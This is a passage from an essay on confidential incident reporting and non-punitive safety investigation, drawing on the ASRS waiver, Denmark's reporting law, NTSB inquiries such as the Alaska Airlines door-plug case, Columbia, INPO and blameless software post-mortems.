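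In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed the ASRS from 1980 to 1996, distinguishes two kinds of protection. Use immunity is a promise not to use a report against the person who files it, and transactional immunity is a promise not to penalise that person for the event at all. He thinks a reporting system could perhaps succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. The FAA's failed programme had promised both, and pilots did not believe it. So the waiver alone can't explain the jump in reports in 1976, because the FAA had offered pilots one the year before. Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains more of it. But pilots' and controllers' organisations also began urging their members to take part, and nobody can separate the effect of their endorsement from that of NASA's independence.

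### One report, step by step

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, descends to 9,000 feet instead of 10,000, and passes too close to another aircraft, but nobody is hurt. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot has ten days to send NASA a written report, by post or online, starting from the violation or from the day the pilot learned of it or should have learned of it.

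The form includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. A lawyer at the ASRS first reads the report for evidence of a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, leaving the names in and sending copies to the FAA. This report involves neither, so it goes to an analyst who knows that branch of aviation and may telephone the pilot for more detail. In 1979, analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached roughly 70% of those.

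NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. The analyst deletes the names of people and companies, and anything else that could identify them. After that, the pilot holds the only proof of having filed, and NASA can no longer ask further questions. Reynard says the strip came with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the ASRS newsletter. He thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no result.

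The analyst also records what made the error possible and what kept it from becoming an accident, but may not check the story with anyone else, so the database holds unverified accounts. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever could remove it. Eisenbraun describes a pilot near Las Vegas who was flying over mountains on a moonless night when a controller told him he could descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and after NASA passed the problem on, the FAA changed its procedures there.

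Meanwhile, the FAA may hear about the missed altitude from the controller. It can't ask NASA who reported it, but it can investigate and make a formal finding that the pilot broke the rules. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no evident lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
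- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within the ten days.

The system probably loses little information by excluding accidents, because they are hard to hide and accident investigation boards have their own ways of establishing the facts.

By April 2026 the ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Alerts have become much rarer relative to reports. In the programme's first quarter NASA issued 130 alerts, or one for every 11 reports, while the fifty-year average is about one for every 280. Later reports may mostly repeat known hazards, or analysts may have become more selective.

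### Filing a report as insurance

The original waiver was broader. Until 1979, a report by anyone involved in an incident protected everyone involved, and the FAA stopped investigating once it learned that a report existed. That year the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, said that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," and proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the anonymity.

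Figures from 1976 and 1977 supported Bond's case. The FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in those years, and immunity blocked another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to protect themselves by filing a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that losing the system would hardly matter, because the FAA already knew about most of the problems reported through it.

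Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the damage. By his count, about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within the 45 days allowed, and another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. A separate check suggested that only about 3% of the 5,500 reports filed each year concerned enforcement matters. It is therefore unlikely that most reporters were escaping an actual case, though many may have filed as a precaution against a case that was never brought.

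The two sides compromised, and most of the present conditions date from then. A report now protects only the person who files it, and that person has to prove it was filed. The FAA can still finish its investigation, and if it finds a violation, the person cannot get a waiver of penalty for the next one. At first a single finding ruled out the waiver permanently, but now only findings from the past five years count.

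The exclusions and the repeat limit answer much of Bond's objection. A pilot can't plan a violation and then use a form to avoid the penalty, and a careless pilot can't rely on the waiver repeatedly. Judges enforce the exclusions. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's account, describes a pilot who lost the waiver because his conduct, though not deliberate, did not count as inadvertent.

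The limits don't stop people from filing purely to protect themselves, and probably shouldn't. NASA now closes its advice to pilots with "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", which is close to the instruction Bond cited as abuse. Someone who files for self-protection can still reveal a misleading chart, but is more likely to exaggerate the chart's part in the error, and the analyst has no way to check.

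Eisenbraun feared that narrowing the waiver would discourage reports, particularly from pilots who already had a violation on record. NASA still won't reveal these pilots' names and the FAA still can't use their reports, so filing does not expose them, but it no longer gets them a waiver. The total number of reports did not collapse. The ASRS received 2,568 in March 1996 alone, nearly half of what it had received in a whole year before the change. Air traffic also grew, so the narrower waiver may still have deterred some people, but blanket immunity was evidently not essential. Reynard reports general agreement that keeping blanket immunity would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

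### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007). Air traffic controllers were also not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In 2000 the chairman of their association went on national television to explain the obstacles to reporting. Parliament took up the matter and in 2001 voted unanimously to change the law to restrict disclosure.

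SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes how the Danish law both requires reporting and protects people who report. Controllers, pilots and certified mechanics must report specified kinds of event, and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours get immunity from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaking the confidentiality of a report is an offence. The employer can still retrain a controller or withdraw a certificate, as long as the aim is to ensure competence, not to punish.

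One provision gives people a reason to report even when they suspect that someone else will. If a pilot reports a dangerous situation that a controller created, the controller's role is likely to be discovered, and the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting the situation too.

The best-known figures come from GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international network of aviation organisations. In the first year under the law, reports of losses of separation to Danish air traffic control roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Air traffic control received 980 reports in total that year, but these also covered events such as runway incursions, equipment failures and departures from procedure. The total is therefore not comparable with the previous year's 15 reports, which were all losses of separation.

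Pilots' reports also rose, by more than 75% according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The paper gives a total of 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002, about 24% of them from air traffic control. The rise lasted, and Christensen counted 20,722 reports by March 2007, an average of 308 a month.

The tripling in reports can't be attributed to immunity alone, because the same law introduced a fine for not reporting. The air traffic control company also set up a new investigation department, briefed its controllers at length and let them report from any computer. The fall in reports after 1997 is narrower evidence but probably better, since the main change that year was that outsiders could read the reports.

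In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon writes that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, blamed the case for a 50% fall in reporting. If Eurocontrol was right, a trial can discourage reporting even when it ends without a penalty.

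Dekker and Laursen conclude that reporting systems which became confidential "all show a huge increase" in willingness to report, and that reports decrease or stop when courts threaten to expose the people who made them. Their evidence includes the Danish figures, so their conclusion doesn't independently confirm the Danish case. They also infer that organisations learn more when they receive more reports, which holds only if somebody acts on the reports.

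### The European rule

The European Union adopted the same combination of duty and protection. A 2003 directive required member states to set up mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting systems and to exchange what they learned. Regulation 376/2014 replaced it and applies directly in every member state. Traficom's *Reporting culture* quotes the regulation's definition of an occurrence, which includes any safety-related event that could endanger an aircraft or a person if not corrected, and so covers near misses as well as accidents.

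The regulation requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, and it provides a voluntary channel for reporting other occurrences. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. States may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report. This last protection is subject to national criminal law, so it may not prevent every prosecution like the Dutch one.

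Reynard argued that compulsory systems bring in more reports but more superficial ones, from people who don't trust how the authorities will use them. The reporting inequality also implies that a fine for not reporting has little effect when nobody else saw the event, so the reporting of such near misses depends mostly on protection from penalty.

### What report counts can measure

People choose whether to report, so the reports are not a random sample of what goes wrong, and the mix of reporters can change a lot. Controllers sent 44.5% of ASRS reports in a 1979 analysis but only about 3% in March 1996 and February 2026, though they can't have stopped seeing hazards. Many now have their own reporting programme, and the ASRS waiver no longer applies to them, but their share had already fallen by 1996.

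The counts also lack a denominator, the number of flights on which the same thing could have happened. If 40 pilots complain about the approach to one airport and 10 about another, the first approach may be more confusing, or the first airport may have four times the traffic. Dividing by the number of flights would still not give the error rate, because willingness to report also varies, as it did on Edmondson's hospital wards. US government auditors warned in GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989) that such reports are often subjective and limited as a guide to overall safety. ACSF (2026), a review of a voluntary scheme for business aviation, concludes that the scheme's data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

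None of this matters much when the aim is to find a hazard. Two credible reports were enough to show that controllers at Las Vegas were sending pilots too low, and the FAA corrected the procedure without needing an error rate.

A change in the number of reports does not by itself show whether a remedy worked, because people's willingness to report may have changed too. Early Danish reports included many cases of aircraft that had nearly strayed onto a runway. Analysts traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout, and the authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported runway incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have taught pilots first to report incursions and then to avoid them, but some of the fall could also be due to pilots losing interest in reporting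 after the campaign ended.

Crediting confidential reporting with aviation's safety record is harder still, because aircraft, navigation equipment, air traffic control and training all improved over the same decades, and regulators continued to enforce the rules. No country introduced immunity while keeping everything else the same. NASA says the ASRS contributed to crew training in teamwork, to collision warning systems and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. These are plausible, but NASA is describing its own programme, and it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Reynard concedes that nobody can document an accident that did not happen, but still thinks it reasonable to believe that the system has saved lives, which seems fair.

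The early evaluations came from people with something at stake. Bond said the FAA's regional directors unanimously believed they had learned nothing significant from the ASRS. The system's advisory committee, which represented its users, called it a proven source of safety benefits. Yet the committee admitted in 1979 that the ASRS had "not yet been the cause of significant changes" in how aviation was organised.

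A known hazard can also persist despite decades of good reporting. On 24 May 2013, two aircraft had a close call near Washington's Reagan National Airport, but both landed safely. On 29 January 2025, almost 49 years after the ASRS opened, an airliner approaching the same runway collided with an army helicopter on the same route, killing 67 people. According to The Air Current's *The night everything at DCA finally went wrong*, many of the problems behind the earlier close call had remained, including an airspace design that left controllers almost no margin for error.

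## Investigation by bodies that do not punish

The NTSB took a year to investigate the Washington collision and then published 75 findings and 50 recommendations. The aviation magazine Airways points out that the NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt any of the recommendations. It also has no power to fine or prosecute.

Congress designed the NTSB to carry out third-party investigations, in which the investigator neither ran the system that failed nor answers to those who did. Congress also kept it separate from the regulator and the prosecutors, and each separation solves a different problem.

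### What each separation buys

If the delivery firm investigates why its van rolled, its reviewers will know the depot and the vans, but they may report to the manager who set the schedule. Outside investigators can blame the schedule without risking their jobs. But they know less about vans and depend on the firm for much of the evidence, so they need a way to use the firm's experts without letting them write the conclusions.

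Separation from the regulator matters because the regulator may have helped to cause the accident. The FAA writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. According to an archived NTSB page, the board is independent because it often has to examine a government agency's role in an accident. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974, and the next year the board criticised the FAA in its report on TWA Flight 514.

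Witnesses talk more easily when an investigation is separate from prosecution, because a suspect's lawyer will usually advise silence. The separation also changes what investigators look for. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed an offence. Evidence that forty colleagues did the same thing weakens that case, but it may be the most useful evidence for someone trying to prevent the next accident.

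ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the international rule in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 civil aviation treaty. Under the annex, the "sole objective" of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The rule does not forbid trials. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires only that any proceedings to apportion blame be separate from the investigation, so the Dutch prosecutors who charged three controllers over the Amsterdam incident did not break the rule merely by bringing a case.

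American law also limits the use of accident reports in lawsuits. Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". Without this rule, a passenger's lawyer could read the NTSB's findings to a jury, and the NTSB would in effect be deciding who pays. Every company involved would have a reason to dispute each sentence of the report. Courts enforce the rule. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge excluded both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

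The definition in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, limits the protection to the report that contains the board's own determinations, such as the cause. Courts do admit the investigators' factual reports. The statute covers suits for damages and does not mention criminal trials. It also does not promise witnesses anonymity or immunity, so a mechanic who talks to the NTSB has much less protection than a pilot who reports to NASA's confidential system.

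The NTSB also has some connection to punishment. It hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and mariners against FAA or Coast Guard penalties, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Its judges handle these appeals, not its investigators.

### How the NTSB runs an inquiry

An inquiry begins when the NTSB learns of an accident and its managers decide whether to send a team. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a usual target of 12 to 24 months for finishing. If the event turns out to be a crime, the local police or the FBI takes the lead.

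Each NTSB investigator at the scene heads a working group in one field. Most of the other members come from the "parties", organisations that the NTSB invites to help. For an air accident, the parties generally include the FAA, the airline, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, and the makers of the aircraft and its engines. The NTSB needs their help because it has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport.

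The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out limits on what parties may do. They can send only people with technical knowledge, and nobody who works on legal claims. Their representatives report to the NTSB. Each group writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy and the NTSB publishes in a public docket. The NTSB can subpoena records or witnesses that a company withholds, and it sometimes questions people under oath at a public hearing.

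NTSB staff then analyse the evidence and draft the final report without the parties, though the parties may submit proposed findings, which also go into the docket. Five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote in public on the probable cause and the recommendations. Staff then follow up each recommendation until the NTSB closes it, which usually takes several years.

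The weak point is fact-gathering, in which the parties take part. A manufacturer that may owe millions in damages helps establish what went wrong with its own product, and sees the evidence long before the people suing it do. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of how the NTSB works, recommended strengthening the party process. Excluding manufacturers would be a poor remedy, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The NTSB's main protection is its power to decide who remains a party to the investigation.

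### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely.

Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused when the plug moved, so investigators concluded that the bolts were already missing. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the omission to Boeing's factory at Renton, near Seattle. On 18 September 2023, Boeing staff opened the plug so that a contractor could replace five faulty rivets next to it. Someone closed it the following day. A photograph one worker texted to another that evening shows the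 plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

Boeing's procedures required staff to write a removal record whenever they disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record would have listed the bolts to put back and triggered a new inspection, but nobody wrote one. The inspector who signed off the area the next day checked only that others had signed for the rivet work, and did not look at the aircraft.

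The NTSB never found out who did the work. Only members of the door team were allowed to open or close a plug, and the one who usually did it was on leave on both days. According to an entry in the factory's messaging system, the team's manager reported that a mechanic was opening the door, but the manager later told investigators that he did not remember asking for this. No member of the door team was on duty when the plug was closed. Everyone the NTSB interviewed said they did not know who had opened or closed it.

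In Congress, questions about the missing record of the door plug work quickly turned into a search for workers' names. AVweb's *NTSB Chair Not Pleased With Boeing’s Cooperation On Door Plug Probe* reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate hearing on 6 March 2024 that Boeing had not supplied documents and information despite repeated requests. In a transcript from Senator Cantwell's office (2024), the senator recalls a joke among Boeing workers that a plane will fly once the paperwork weighs more than the plane. Boeing told Congress that it could find no record of the work, and later gave the NTSB a list of the door team.

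Homendy had asked for those names because investigators needed people to interview. But later that month she told senators she worried that attention to individual front-line workers would discourage them from coming forward. The public does not need to know who the witnesses are, and the final report identifies Boeing's production workers by job instead of by name.

By then the workers had another reason to be careful. Within days of the hearing, newspapers reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into the blowout. Michigan Public (2024) also reported that at least two groups of passengers were suing Boeing and the airline. AVweb noted that the criminal inquiry might be discouraging employees from cooperating fully. The NTSB could promise only that it was not itself looking for someone to blame, because it did not control the prosecutors.

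In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality briefed journalists on quality improvements at the company and also discussed the accident. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the briefing included unpublished evidence and speculation about the cause, both of which Boeing had agreed in writing not to release. The briefing also presented the inquiry as a search for the person who had done the work. In a letter to Boeing's chief executive, the NTSB (2024) called this false and said it was "not placing blame on any individual or assessing liability".

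The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the inquiry but decided instead to cut off the company's access to new evidence, summon its witnesses by subpoena and bar it from questioning anyone at the public hearing. The NTSB could not impose a fine. It also gave details of the disclosure to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over two earlier crashes. The referral concerned the company's breach of the rules, not anything a worker had told investigators, but that might not have done much to reassure nervous mechanics.

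The briefing shows how easily a search for a culprit can go wrong. The executive told reporters that "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. At the hearing in August, investigators took her through the timeline, and she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug.

In June 2025, the board determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for workers to follow the removal procedure reliably. The instruction on when to write a removal record was more than 50 pages long, and more of it covered when a record was unnecessary than when one was needed. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, it came up in 16 compliance cases between Boeing and the FAA, nine of which Boeing had reported itself.

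So the hazard was known, and people had been reporting it. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies, but the problem continued. In the year before the plug was opened, FAA inspectors recorded 68 suspected breaches at Renton but never cited that instruction. The board named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause, which would have been awkward for investigators who worked for the FAA.

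At the meeting where the board adopted the report, Homendy said in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation* that such an accident "does not happen because of an individual, or even a group of individuals". This goes a little too far. According to investigators, any one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout (Michigan Public, 2025), so somebody's omission was a necessary part of the cause. The omission wasn't sufficient, because a proper record and an inspection would probably have caught it.

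Because the NTSB did not know who did the work, it could not establish whether that person had received enough training to understand why the record mattered, which bears directly on its main finding. But it could still recommend a clearer instruction, structured training and a redesigned plug, all of which work regardless of who forgot the bolts. Boeing's new design includes devices that hold the plug in place even if the bolts are missing, and lanyards that leave removed bolts hanging in plain sight.

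The NTSB raises the possibility that fear kept witnesses quiet, but does not claim to know. Some production workers told investigators that they feared reprisals or being seen as troublemakers, while several others were comfortable raising concerns. The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's staff to get a better answer, but dropped the plan after a seven-week strike intervened. Some witnesses may instead not have known or remembered what happened, because investigators were asking about a small job on one of the 30 or more aircraft that the factory built each month.

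### Columbia and Challenger

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia went further than the NTSB does to protect witnesses. About 82 seconds after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the wing through the damage as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

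NASA set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board within hours of the accident, under an existing plan. Critics doubted that a board created by NASA could be independent, so NASA rewrote the charter and the board added outside members. Its chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, followed a practice from military aviation by promising witnesses that their statements to investigators would stay confidential. Some members of Congress objected that the public was entitled to the testimony.

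Investigators can promise not to use witnesses' words for punishment and still criticise an organisation severely, including the people in charge. The board, which had given witnesses confidentiality, wrote in its report of August 2003 that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". Engineers had asked three times for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers had not obtained them. The board wrote that managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. It named some of the managers and described their decisions in detail.

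It is harder to judge how much the promise contributed. Emails and recordings of meetings supplied much of the evidence about managers, and the board would have had those anyway. Confidential interviews probably helped the board most in understanding why worried engineers had stopped pressing their case.

Foam had come loose on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had usable pictures, although the shuttle's original design requirements did not allow debris to hit it. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 shuttle accident. In that accident, a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

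Vaughan at first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. After years of studying NASA's documents and the interviews from the official inquiry, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Engineers had first seen damage to a seal in 1981. They analysed it, decided that the margin of safety was adequate, and recorded it as an acceptable risk through the proper channels. When they later saw worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People could defend each decision, but together the decisions led to a launch that should not have happened.

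An inquiry limited to finding rule-breakers would have missed most of this. Vaughan's account is less convincing as a complete defence of the people involved. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold. NASA's managers challenged them, and the company's managers then reversed the advice. The managers didn't have to break a rule to do this, but they had heard a specific warning and rejected it.

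The Columbia board consulted Vaughan and devoted a chapter to the parallels with the Challenger accident. It found that 17 years later, despite a presidential commission's investigation and a redesigned seal, NASA had still not fully corrected the organisational failures behind that accident. The commission's technical advice had a more lasting effect than its advice on how NASA made decisions.

### Grading executives in private

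The American nuclear industry tried to protect candour while ensuring that poor performance still had consequences for the people in charge. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the electricity companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is named for the companies' discovery that an accident at one of them could turn the public against all of them.

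INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes people who work at other companies' plants, so they know what good practice looks like and what operators tend to hide. They spend about two weeks watching staff work, then give the company a detailed report and a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO publishes neither the report nor the grade, so plant staff can speak frankly without their remarks appearing in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

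A poor grade has consequences for the chief executive and the company, but need not have any for the control-room operator who described the problem. At an annual meeting, INPO's president shows the grades to the chief executives of all the companies, and those with poor grades have to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs the company money.

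Rees's most revealing case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its top two executives soon left. Rees therefore treats INPO and the regulator as partners, with INPO's peer pressure backed by the regulator's power to shut a plant.

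American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the early 1980s. INPO deserves some of the credit, as do tighter regulation and the expensive repairs that followed Three Mile Island. Their effects cannot be separated, because no comparable country went long enough without a body like INPO. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are right. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

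### Whether anyone follows the advice

The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its advice, but its reports have led to some changes. Figures for how often the advice is followed depend heavily on who does the counting and who received the advice.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In 2025 it closed 67 with a satisfactory response and 9 with an unsatisfactory one, or 88% satisfactory. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gives an older figure of almost 82%, from when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations. Neither figure measures how long people waited, and the 88% leaves out recommendations that were still open.

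Journalists who looked at the FAA alone found less encouraging results. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, in *Up in the Air*, counted 1,396 recommendations to the FAA since 2000. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash. The FAA may have adopted some of the replacements, so this share may overstate its refusals. Another 187 recommendations were still open, and the NTSB was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of them. Fifteen had been open for more than ten years.

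Railways seem to do much worse. *Trains* magazine's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The NTSB can evidently get very different results from different regulators, even with the same powers.

The FAA can have good reason to refuse a recommendation. It has to show that the benefits of a major new rule justify its costs, a test that the NTSB's recommendations don't have to meet. Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 of the recommendations where the NTSB judged the FAA's response unacceptable. Some of those proposals may have cost more than they were worth. An agency that doesn't bear the cost of its recommendations will sometimes ask for too much, so it is reasonable to have a second agency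 weigh that cost.

The door-plug accident shows what can happen after a regulator declines a safety recommendation. In 2011 the NTSB asked the FAA to require training in how crews talk to each other while wearing oxygen masks. The FAA instead issued guidance with one sentence on the subject, and in 2018 the NTSB closed the recommendation, classing the FAA's response as unacceptable. During the accident, the Alaska Airlines pilots took off their masks and could not hear each other or air traffic control, because they had never practised switching their microphones back. They put the masks on again and landed safely.

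In 2025 the NTSB asked for less, recommending only that the FAA "encourage" airlines to review this training, because the FAA had already declined to require it. The FAA will find that easier to accept, so the adoption rate may rise. But a board can get a high adoption rate by asking only for what the regulator was already willing to do, so a high rate is weak evidence that the board is changing much.

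Accepted remedies do not always work either. The FAA had accepted all of Boeing's corrections to its removal procedure. After the loss of Columbia, the board made 29 recommendations and told NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. NASA spent two and a half years on the work. When Discovery launched in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank, though it missed the shuttle.

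How quickly recommendations are adopted seems to depend on public attention and on who has to act. After the Washington collision, the Transportation Secretary acted immediately on the NTSB's urgent recommendations of March 2025, but changes that needed legislation took longer. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that in July 2026 the House and the Senate still had competing bills. One proposed requirement was a display that, in simulations, could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision.

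By one board member's count, Boeing took at least 20 actions before the NTSB issued its final report and recommendations, including revising its removal procedure and adding inspections. During those months, the FAA ordered Boeing to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems, passengers were suing it, and prosecutors were investigating. The NTSB's inquiry helped show Boeing what to repair, but the pressure to repair it came at least partly from people who could penalise the company.

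## How software companies run a blameless review

When a website goes down, the company that owns it usually conducts its own investigation, and the reviewers may include the engineer whose command started the outage. Several technology companies adopted blameless review for these investigations during the 2010s, and some have published detailed procedures.

### From hospitals to websites

Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, wrote *How Complex Systems Fail* to explain patient safety. Like Reason, he argues that a catastrophe happens only when several small flaws combine, so it is a mistake to attribute an accident to one "root cause". He also describes everything people do at work as a gamble. After an accident, the gamble that failed looks like a blunder, but nobody examines the ones that succeeded.

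John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, used his blog, Kitchen Soap, to recommend Cook's essay to everyone in his industry. In his own 2012 essay, *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, he described how the online marketplace reviewed its failures. Drawing on Dekker, he made the familiar argument that engineers who expect punishment leave out details that others need. He denied that blameless review frees engineers from responsibility. He expected them to explain their mistakes in full, help devise the remedies and teach colleagues to avoid the same error, and he reported that most engineers he knew found this worthwhile.

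*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's first book on keeping large services running, sets out a full procedure for blameless reviews. A chapter with the same title in Google's later workbook adds a worked example.

### What happens in a review

Google's teams decide in advance which events need a post-mortem. Common triggers are any loss of data, a user-visible outage that exceeds a set threshold, a slow recovery, and monitoring that failed to raise the alarm. Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for one. Fixing the criteria beforehand makes starting a post-mortem less likely to look like an accusation.

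The people involved then reconstruct what happened. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes staff building the timeline together, and Google's tools copy chat logs and other records into the draft automatically. Allspaw wants each engineer to say what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Engineers can seldom hide what they did, because computers usually log the commands, but only they know what they expected a command to do, so fear of punishment threatens that part of the account most.

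Reviewers also apply Dekker's principle of local rationality by asking why each action made sense at the time. Allspaw assumes that every action made sense to the person who took it. This is nearly true by definition, and it applies to reckless engineers as well as careful ones. The question is still useful, because the answer is often something the company can change, such as a misleading screen or an out-of-date manual.

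Software companies have only partly accepted Cook's objection to root causes. Google still tells reviewers to check that "the root cause" was deep enough, though elsewhere it writes of several causes. J. Paul Reed, a consultant who studied post-mortems for a master's thesis, reports in *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* that developers at one company used the term "root cause" twice as often as security engineers, while operations staff seldom used it. The wording matters because reviewers looking for one cause can stop when they find it, whereas a list of contributing factors gives them several things to fix.

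The review should produce action items, which are the changes that people will make. In Google's model, each item has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody can check. "Improve monitoring" is too vague to check, so an item might instead call for an alert that goes off when a set share of machines disappears. Google's description does not include deadlines, though they would show when an item is overdue.

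Senior engineers check the draft for gaps, and then everyone at the company can read it by default. Staff discuss old post-mortems in reading clubs, and new engineers act out past incidents in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune.

### One outage, written up twice

Google's workbook compares a bad and a good post-mortem of a real outage. In a rented data centre, staff were retiring a rack of machines that relay traffic between users and Google. The software erased the rack's disks, as intended, but a later step failed, so staff ran the process again. The list of machines to erase was now empty because the first run had erased them all. The software treated an empty list as no restriction, and within minutes it erased the disks of every such machine in the world. Traffic went straight to Google's main data centres instead. Few users noticed, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

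A blaming account of this might read:

> An engineer carelessly reran the erase process without checking the list, and wiped every relay machine we have. Action: engineers must be more careful.

A blameless one might read:

> An engineer reran the process after a later step had failed. The list of machines to erase was empty because the first run had succeeded, and the software treated an empty list as every machine. Nothing limited how many machines one command could erase. The action items are to reject empty lists and cap the number of machines that any command can affect.

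Both versions report that an engineer reran the process. The blaming version gives no further explanation, so its only remedy is more care, while the blameless one explains why an ordinary retry was so destructive. Google's example of a bad post-mortem holds one named engineer solely responsible, mentions "careless ignorance" and proposes to make humans "less error-prone". It came out four months after the outage, while the good example came out in less than a week.

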